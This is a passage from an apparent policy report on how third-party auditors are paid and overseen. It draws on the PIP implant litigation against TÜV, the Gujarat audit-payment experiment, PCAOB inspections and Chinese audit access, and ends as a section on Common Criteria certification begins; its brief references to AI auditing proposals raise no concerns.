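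Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* criticized the judgment for raising more questions than it answered. One difficulty is that a notified body had to search for evidence only once it already had some, so an auditor who never opened the purchasing records might never find a reason to open them. French judges avoided this problem because TÜV's auditors acknowledged having checked PIP's purchasing department. A certifier that had checked less could perhaps have defended itself better, so the law may create an odd incentive to check less.

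### Different results in Germany and France

The German Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients and sent the dispute back to a lower court.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was at fault. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV had "neglected its duties of checking and vigilance", as Jeanneaud reported, and TÜV had to pay victims €5.8 million. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault, so the women who had received money were told to repay it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Cour de cassation annulled that decision in October 2018 because the appeal court had not considered whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch between gel purchases and implants, according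 to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

Meanwhile, the Toulon court had heard claims from a second, much larger group. In January 2017 it ordered TÜV to pay 20,000 women a provisional €3,000 each, or €60 million in all. The appeal court upheld this in February 2021 for 13,456 women, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon du 20 janvier* (2021). It rejected the claims of 6,205 others because their documents did not establish that they had received the implant model TÜV had certified.

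Other appeal courts ruled differently. Versailles ruled in TÜV's favour in January 2021. In May the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held TÜV and its French subsidiary liable, but only for a limited period, from September 2006 to April 2010 according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Individual awards after medical assessment have been larger than the provisional sums. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported that the first 13 women to receive them got between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each.

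In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of checking and vigilance. It also upheld the liability of TÜV's French subsidiary, whose auditors had taken part in the visits. But it annulled the order to compensate everyone for implants going back to April 2001, because the fraud began only in late 2002 and the clearest clue dated from 2004. It sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that in January and June 2024 the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have exposed the defect.

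TÜV can also point to the criminal case, in which PIP's managers were convicted of aggravated deception and fraud. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the court recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP. This is compatible with the civil rulings, because PIP could have deceived TÜV and TÜV could still have missed a chance to notice. TÜV may also have been too close to PIP. According to Prescrire, a French journal on medicines, the Cour de cassation noted that TÜV's French subsidiary had combined its auditing with managing the certification's finances.

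### The authority above the certifier

Member states designated notified bodies under the Directive and had to ensure they met criteria for independence, scientific staff and insurance. In Germany this was the job of ZLG, an office that the federal states run jointly. A German authority therefore supervised the certifier of a French factory whose implants went to women in dozens of countries.

Neither the Court of Justice nor the Cour de cassation examined ZLG's work, so their judgments do not establish how closely it supervised TÜV. Under the Directive, ZLG had little reason to object to TÜV's work at PIP. An assessor who compared TÜV's files with the rules would have found periodic visits, reports and renewals, and the lack of surprise visits broke no rule. Watching an audit at PIP might not have helped either, because PIP would have hidden the gel for that visit too. ZLG would have had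 to ask whether TÜV's methods could detect a client that was lying.

The evidence that exposed PIP came from outside the certification chain. Doctors noticed that its implants were rupturing unusually often, and the French medical products agency inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The agency had far better information at the time of the inspection than TÜV had in 2004. Citing an official French report, TÜV told the courts that PIP's rupture rate was about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers, and rose only at the end of 2009. If so, waiting for injuries would have been a poor substitute for a good audit.

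### Surprise visits and joint assessments

The European Commission issued Recommendation 2013/473/EU before the EU had agreed on a new law. It asked notified bodies, which certify devices, to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. It also asked them to compare the quantities of critical materials with the quantities of finished products, a check that would have exposed PIP.

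The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made such checks binding. Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, presented the regulation, which took five years of work, as the EU's answer to the implant scandal. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample taken from the production line or from finished devices. For class III devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of materials match the quantities of finished devices. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so even the minimum frequency would have meant at least one unannounced visit.

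A surprise visit can miss fraud, because a manufacturer could keep the wrong material at another site, and a test is useful only if it can distinguish one silicone from another. The greater benefit may be that surprise visits make fraud harder to sustain. PIP had to hide its gel for only a few days at a time, on dates it knew in advance. Under the new rules, it would have had to hide the gel every working day and keep its employees quiet.

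In 2013 the EU also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body together with its national authority. Under the 2017 Regulation, the outside team normally has three experts, one from the Commission and two from other member states. The national authority still decides whether to designate the body, but it must take account of the outside experts' views, and other states can object. This resembles the peer evaluation of accreditation bodies, except that the outside experts examine the certifier itself and a public institution above the member states coordinates them.

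### The price of stricter checks

Every notified body had to apply again under the new Regulation, and many did not return. About 80 had operated under the old directives in the early 2010s, but only 20 had been designated under the Regulation when it began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Brexit had removed the British bodies, and some smaller ones had given up the work or merged.

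The remaining bodies had to assess new devices and reassess those already on the market, with more evidence to examine for each. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's proposal to extend the deadlines. Manufacturers and hospitals feared that useful devices would disappear because nobody was available to certify them. A shortage also weakens certifiers' independence by giving them more reason to hurry, even though they have less reason to fear losing a client.

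In 2023 the EU therefore extended the May 2024 deadline by which many devices with old certificates needed new ones. The new deadlines are the end of 2027 for most of the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, provided that the manufacturer applied in time and met other conditions. Some devices approved under the system that failed to stop PIP can thus stay on sale more than a decade after the Regulation was adopted, although some of the stricter surveillance rules already apply to them.

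By 2025 the number of designated bodies had risen to about 50. In December of that year the Commission proposed simplifying the Regulation, in part by replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. Fewer routine renewals would free scarce auditors for other work. PIP passed its renewals in 2002, 2004 and 2007 without difficulty, so dropping some renewals might reduce protection only slightly, as long as those auditors spend part of the freed time on unannounced visits.

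## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

PIP paid for its own audits, but a single case cannot show whether the fees affected TÜV Rheinland's judgement. That would take many similar clients, only some of which choose and pay their auditor, and an independent check on the accuracy of the audit reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that came close to this. The four economists worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and followed 473 factories through two years of pollution audits.

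### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review.

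Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

To find out how inaccurate the audit reports were, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, without warning. One pollutant was suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gas, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of that limit at 73% of plants, and readings above it at 7%. In the repeat measurements, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

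The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. That rules out two innocent explanations: that plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, and that the government set the limit at a level most plants already met. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean plants than the auditors reported. An auditor who wants to please a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so auditors probably made up some of the figures without measuring anything.

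Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day, much as PIP hid its gel before announced visits. This may account for some of the difference, but it would not explain the clustering or the low prices.

### What the researchers changed

The researchers randomly placed 233 of the plants in a new system and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised for the study. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the chance of a check but not which readings the colleges would check.

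In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings to put different pollutants on a common scale. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score meant under-reporting. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same.

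More auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, and those who took part could still work for ordinary clients. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports under the two sets of incentives.

### More honest reports and somewhat cleaner plants

The table compares auditors' readings with the repeat measurements near the end of the second year. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they are sums of estimates by Duflo and colleagues.

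| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, repeats | New system, auditors | New system, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points too often. The new system cut this by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

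The same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned the firm to the plant than when the plant had hired it. These firms were evidently able to report less favorable results. The within-firm estimate is less certain when it also accounts for the repeat measurements, which cover far fewer plants.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the plants that cut pollution were mostly far above the limit. These plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or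 cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

The pollution result depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations. Even so, the evidence that reports became more honest is much stronger than the evidence that plants became cleaner. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

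### Why the four changes are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system was subject to all of the changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. The trial therefore cannot establish how much the source of payment matters. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for AI audits, cites the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common pool pays for them, but this attributes the combined effect of all the changes to one of them.

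Some parts of the reform would probably do little alone. If a pool paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would get more work. Random assignment would stop plants from shopping around, but an auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would still be tempted to skip them. If auditors were paid more but nobody repeated their measurements, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures, and a plant could still offer a bribe.

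The experiment gives some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at their ordinary clients' plants, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. The repeat checks may therefore have mattered as much as who paid the auditors.

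### Evidence from factories and town halls

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

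The estimate compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain it. The buyer nearly always decided who paid, and in interviews the researchers found no sign that this decision depended on a factory's record. But the study had no independent check on what the auditors found at each visit, so the lower count could reflect a real improvement that the statistical controls missed. Leniency by the auditors seems more likely, given the results from Gujarat.

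The effect is also much smaller than in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the buyers generally wanted the audits and could drop a careless auditing company, even when the factory paid. In Gujarat, the plant both chose and paid the auditor. If this difference explains the smaller effect, the power to choose and dismiss the auditor may matter more than who pays.

Familiarity had a smaller effect, with audits finding 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which private monitors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell other services to the client.

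Nobody appears to have repeated the full Gujarat trial elsewhere, but an Italian reform offers evidence on the choice of auditor. In 2011, Italy began assigning the auditors of towns' finances at random instead of letting mayors appoint them. The change reached towns at different times, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns before and after it. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mostly because they raised more tax. The gains were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. They were also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so random assignment that ignores expertise could lose some of the benefit.

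India has since adopted random assignment of auditors in national rules, which also provide for auditor certification and a code of conduct, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. If the agency monitors auditors only by reading their reports, the rules will lack the repeat measurements that could catch invented figures in Gujarat.

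### Can reputation, liability or accreditation do the same job?

Clients almost always pay their own auditors, and defenders of this practice argue that other pressures can keep auditors honest. In *Beyond the Headlines*, a defence of auditing, the large carbon credit registry Verra asks who else would pay. Verra argues that oversight matters more than the source of the fee, and points out that its auditors need accreditation from members of IAF's recognition arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that client-paid auditors may do better work if they disclose the terms and follow industry standards.

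The Gujarat data offer some evidence that auditors benefit from a reputation for accuracy. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that ordinary plants had hired. Two were about right and fifteen appeared to under-report pollution, though the result was statistically clear for only seven. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties, perhaps because clean plants hired honest auditors to set themselves apart from dirty ones. With so few firms, the figures on pay are too imprecise to rely on. Even if honest firms did earn more, most of the market remained inaccurate because dirty plants had no reason to hire them.

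The trial makes liability harder to judge because it did not change whether people harmed by pollution could sue an auditor. Auditors could already lose their certification for a false report, but that threat had little effect while nobody was checking the reports. A right to sue has a similar weakness if victims cannot find out that a report was wrong. The women with PIP implants learned of the fraud only after inspectors had found the gel.

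The trial offers some evidence about accreditation, because the regulator had approved every audit firm based on its staff's qualifications and its ability to take and analyse samples. The same firms reported much more honestly once their incentives changed, so the approvals may have been accurate, and competence was not the main problem. A proper accreditation body would also assess impartiality and watch some audits, so it might do better than the Gujarat regulator. But an auditor who invents figures can still take careful measurements while an assessor is watching. An unannounced repeat measurement checks work the auditor did without knowing it would be checked.

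Carbon offsets provide a weaker test of accreditation. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) argues that auditors cannot guarantee the credits because project developers choose and pay the auditors. In a reply to Verra, reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, Giles and Coglianese report that 21 of 33 Verra-approved auditors had worked on at least one of 95 projects known to have claimed too many credits. Verra objects that they deliberately picked bad projects and that four auditors were responsible for most of the faulty validations. Giles and Coglianese answer that they only wanted to know whether the failures were confined to a few auditors.

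The finding makes it hard to blame a handful of bad firms, but it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The 95 projects had 305 audits, and many of the active auditors would probably have audited at least one of the projects anyway. Some may have correctly applied rules that were too generous. There was also no comparison group of projects whose auditors someone else had chosen and paid.

### Work that nobody can measure again

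The colleges in Gujarat could expose a false report because everyone agreed on what to measure. Auditors and colleges used the same technology and standard procedures, and a plant's emissions a week or two later were usually a fair guide to what the auditor should have found. Emissions vary from day to day, so one disagreement proves little, but if an audit firm's readings are nearly always lower than the colleges' repeat readings, that suggests false reporting.

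A carbon auditor may have to judge how much forest would have survived without the project. No instrument can measure that, and a second auditor may disagree only because they made different assumptions. Giles and Coglianese argue that such judgements leave more room for unconscious bias towards the client. Repeat checks on AI systems face a similar difficulty wherever assessors lack an agreed measure, as they still do for many kinds of bias and robustness.

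Random assignment and a central pool would still be possible in such fields, but someone would need the authority to impose them on clients. Pay for accuracy would be harder to copy. If the only benchmark is another auditor's opinion, a bonus for matching it could reward auditors for giving the conventional answer, even when they noticed something the other auditor missed.

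## Financial auditing before and after public inspection

The engineering colleges in Gujarat checked audits by repeating one measurement, but a company's accounts contain too many judgements for that. Outsiders can instead read the financial auditor's working papers, a file of the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. In the United States, other accounting firms reviewed these files until 2002. The job then passed to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit regulator that Congress created after the collapse of the energy company Enron.

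### When accounting firms reviewed one another

In 1977, after a series of audit failures, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) set up a section for firms that audited public companies. By 2001 it had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Every three years, each firm had to let other accountants review its work. An AICPA committee considered the reviewers' report and placed it in a public file. The Public Oversight Board, which had five members and a small staff, monitored the programme.

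The reviewers read a sample of a firm's audits to test whether the firm had a sound quality control system and followed it. The best result, an "unmodified" report, gave reasonable assurance about the system but none about any particular audit. Outsiders still relied on these results, including the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. In 1996 it used peer review statistics to conclude that most firms had effective quality control.

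Peer review had consequences for some firms. From 1978 to mid-2001, the AICPA committee imposed outside oversight of a firm's internal monitoring 476 times. In the 2001–2002 round, Ernst & Young gave the mid-sized firm McGladrey & Pullen a modified report, and the section expelled a small firm for not making the improvements it had promised.

Reviews of the five largest firms were less convincing. CNN Money (2002) described a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, which found that these reviews often turned up major mistakes that were ignored in the final assessments. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the Public Oversight Board as their main client, not the firm under review, but the AICPA committee refused. The board later concluded that the process had lost credibility because people saw it as "clubby" and not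 rigorous enough.

A separate AICPA committee looked into lawsuits alleging bad audits. It did not meet the auditors who had done the work and only occasionally saw their working papers. Even so, it found signs of management fraud in 65 of 177 closed cases and questioned the auditors' performance in 34 of those.

### Andersen's favourable review

Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 1998 and again in 2001. In November 2001, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron announced that it would restate its accounts for the previous four years. Deloitte then extended its review to include audits from the Andersen office responsible for Enron, in Houston, which it had not previously selected. It also examined Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transactions behind the restatement.

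It did not examine the Enron audits themselves, because Andersen now faced lawsuits over them and the AICPA section's standards typically excluded audits in litigation. The rule may have protected firms from creating evidence against themselves, but it kept reviewers from checking the audits most likely to have failed.

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Deloitte presented the results of its review of Andersen to the firm's management that month, and its report was unmodified. The review covered the year ending 31 August 2001, a date CNN Money mistakenly gave for the review itself, which would place it before Enron's collapse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*, Andersen announced that Deloitte had examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Accountancy Age's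 *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported some criticisms by Deloitte, including of Andersen's documentation and its communications with audit committees.

The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the outcome. Deloitte may have been right about the firm's procedures, because a firm can have good procedures and still fail badly with one important client. But few investors would have understood the result as a judgment of procedures alone.

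The board had little power over the large firms, whose dues helped pay for it. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had found more than 8,000 breaches of auditor independence rules. The SEC had already asked the board to check other firms, but in May the AICPA section refused to fund the work. The largest firms then agreed to a narrower review. By January 2002, they still had not handed over documents the board requested the previous July. That month the board learned that the SEC had not consulted it while negotiating a new system with the firms, and voted to dissolve itself.

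Public authorities had not done well either. The SEC's legal powers were of little use when it was not reading the accounts. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, found that the SEC had failed to review any of Enron's financial filings after 1997.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. By then a jury had convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm was giving up its public company audits. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

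Under the Act, a firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB's own staff inspect firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The board also sets auditing standards and can punish firms. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and, since 2010, on broker-dealers, so audit firms can no longer stop an investigation by refusing to pay for it. CFO Dive put the fee at $306 million for 2026.

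The Act also bars auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping, internal auditing or the design of financial information systems. They may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. An audit's lead partner and reviewing partner must hand over to colleagues after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. The Public Oversight Board had wanted companies to change firms every seven years.

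The company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must hire, pay and supervise the auditor. This takes the decision away from the managers who prepare the accounts, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Congress therefore relied much more on outside checks than on the methods later tried in Gujarat, where auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool.

### How inspectors judge an audit

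PCAOB inspectors select some audits, mostly because they consider them risky, and review only certain parts of each, such as revenue or inventory. The most widely used measure of an audit firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that when the firm signed its opinion, it "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion" on the company's accounts or internal financial controls.

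*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the audit industry's Center for Audit Quality, points out that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor may skip a test on accounts that happen to be correct, or collect plenty of evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Inspections are therefore better at finding missing work than at finding wrong audit opinions.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest results for the six largest firms. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

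| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Smaller firms have generally done worse than the "Big Four". Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported deficiencies in about half of the 2024 inspections at eight mid-sized firms, compared with 39% of all audits inspected that year. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms under a separate programme, and found deficiencies in 66% of those it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

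Inspectors look for risky audits, so these percentages do not estimate the share of all audits that are bad. They are also hard to compare from year to year if inspectors change how they choose audits.

### The sudden improvement in 2025

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000 and argues that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The board had explained the previous year's smaller improvement in a press release and a staff study, but it published no study this time. The four inspection reports were also dated up to two months apart, although the previous year's all had the same date. This could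 mean some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings from the drafts.

The blog post concedes that this is speculation, since the law keeps disputes over draft reports confidential. Some evidence also points the other way. Deficiency rates were already falling before the change of leadership, and Ho and Flook note that preliminary findings had pointed to further improvement in 2025. The new chairman took office only in February 2026. Deloitte had a rate of 4% in 2020, so 5% is not implausibly low for one firm. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

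The odds of 1 in 14,000 rule out chance in which audits were drawn, but little else. A different way of selecting audits could have produced the same fall without any change in the firms' work or the inspectors' standards. If audits improved, companies should have to correct fewer of the accounts that these firms approved, but such corrections can take years to appear. For now, the fall from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 is better evidence of progress than the fall to 8%.

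### Did inspection make audits better?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) believes that public inspection improved auditing. George Botic, a board member and former head of inspections, argues in the PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* that firms work hard to avoid findings. Firms also have a reason to correct weaknesses in their quality control, because the PCAOB keeps its criticisms private if a firm fixes the weaknesses within a year. This probably encourages repairs, but investors cannot see which firms needed them.

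Academic studies give some independent support. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors foreign governments did not let it inspect. The companies with auditors open to inspection received more warnings that they might not survive and more reports of serious weaknesses in their controls. They also showed fewer signs of having manipulated their earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

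Both studies provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, and the other Sarbanes-Oxley reforms took effect at about the same time. Still, the two studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, and both suggest a benefit.

### Complaints about cost, concentration and paperwork

Critics argue that the SEC could do the PCAOB's work for less. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* reports that Senate Republicans expected a merger to save about $771 million over ten years. That is about $77 million a year, compared with a 2025 PCAOB budget of $400 million, so even supporters seem to have expected most of the spending to continue.

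Another complaint is that inspection favours big firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over many clients. Companies audited by the Big Four make up about 80% of the American stock market's value. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. These tended to be the weaker ones, and their former clients got better audits from the replacements. This eases the concern about quality somewhat, but a regulator may hesitate to punish a Big Four firm severely if it fears that the firm would close and leave only three.

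The objection about box-ticking is harder to dismiss, because inspectors judge an audit largely from its file, and a firm can improve its inspection results by documenting more without thinking harder about the client. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis acknowledged complaints that parts of a new standard on firms' quality control cost more than expected and might not improve audits. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping some of the standard's requirements, including one for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

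Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' systems of quality control and use individual audits mainly to check how those systems work in practice. He cites Andersen, where local offices had become too independent for head office to enforce standards. But Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality control system in 2001 and passed it. If inspectors read fewer audit files, or choose them only to test a system they have already judged sound, they could repeat Deloitte's mistake. Logothetis has said file reviews will continue and may increase in some cases. In the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a board member supported more attention to quality control but warned that reviews of individual audits may have done the most to improve audits.

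### The attempt to abolish the board

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC within a year. The vote was 215 to 214 (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the special procedure for budget bills. The provision would therefore have needed 60 votes (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, 2025), and the Senate dropped it.

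The SEC was able to change the board's direction without a new law because it appoints all five members and must approve the board's budget and standards (Thomson Reuters, *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated*, 2025). It cut the 2026 budget to $362 million and the chairman's pay by 52%. The board planned to close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

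Sarbanes-Oxley moved control of the inspectors' funding from the audit firms to the SEC, whose priorities can change after an election. In 2002, the Public Oversight Board had proposed stronger protection for the new oversight body. The heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would have jointly appointed its members, and only a two-thirds vote of the members could have removed one. This might have kept inspections more consistent between administrations, but it would also have made the inspectors less answerable to elected officials.

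### Access to auditors in China

Many Chinese companies listed in New York use auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. These auditors were registered with the PCAOB, but for years the Chinese authorities restricted its access to their working papers, citing sovereignty and the protection of state secrets. American investors therefore received accounts signed by registered auditors whose work no American inspector had been free to examine.

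The issue became urgent in 2020, when the Chinese coffee chain Luckin disclosed that it had invented a large part of its sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

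In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers, and interview the people who had done the audits. Without these terms, the Chinese authorities could have made an incomplete inspection look complete, for example by choosing the files themselves or removing pages from them.

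That autumn, PCAOB staff examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board declared that it had obtained full access, which removed the immediate threat of a trading ban. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. The sample was small, and first inspections often go badly, but until then American investors had been relying on such audits with no way of knowing their quality.

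The PCAOB could have accepted the Chinese authorities' own inspections instead, much as accreditation bodies accept one another's decisions after a peer evaluation. But China had not allowed a comparable evaluation. It gave way when its companies risked losing access to American investors, and it could withdraw its cooperation again. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 70 firms outside the United States, including some in mainland China and Hong Kong.

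## Mutual recognition of software security certificates

Many governments have agreed to rely on one another's security certificates for software and other digital products, whereas the PCAOB insisted on reading Chinese audit files itself. The governments do this under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from May 2000 and uses an international standard called the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). A Japanese ministry can therefore rely on a Swedish laboratory's tests of a firewall instead of repeating them before buying it. The official Common Criteria Portal describes this as the widest mutual recognition available for secure IT products. By August 2025 the arrangement had 36 members, according to the portal's *News and Events*.

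### How a product gets its certificate

The maker of a firewall starts by writing a security target. This document names the exact version of the product, lists the security functions to be evaluated and draws a boundary around the parts that perform them. It also states assumptions about everything outside the boundary, for example that the customer's directory server checks passwords. The laboratory evaluates only what is inside the boundary. In *SoK*, a study of failed and disappointing evaluations, former evaluator Patel (2026) points out that a maker can leave the features its customers use most out of the evaluation and still get a certificate.

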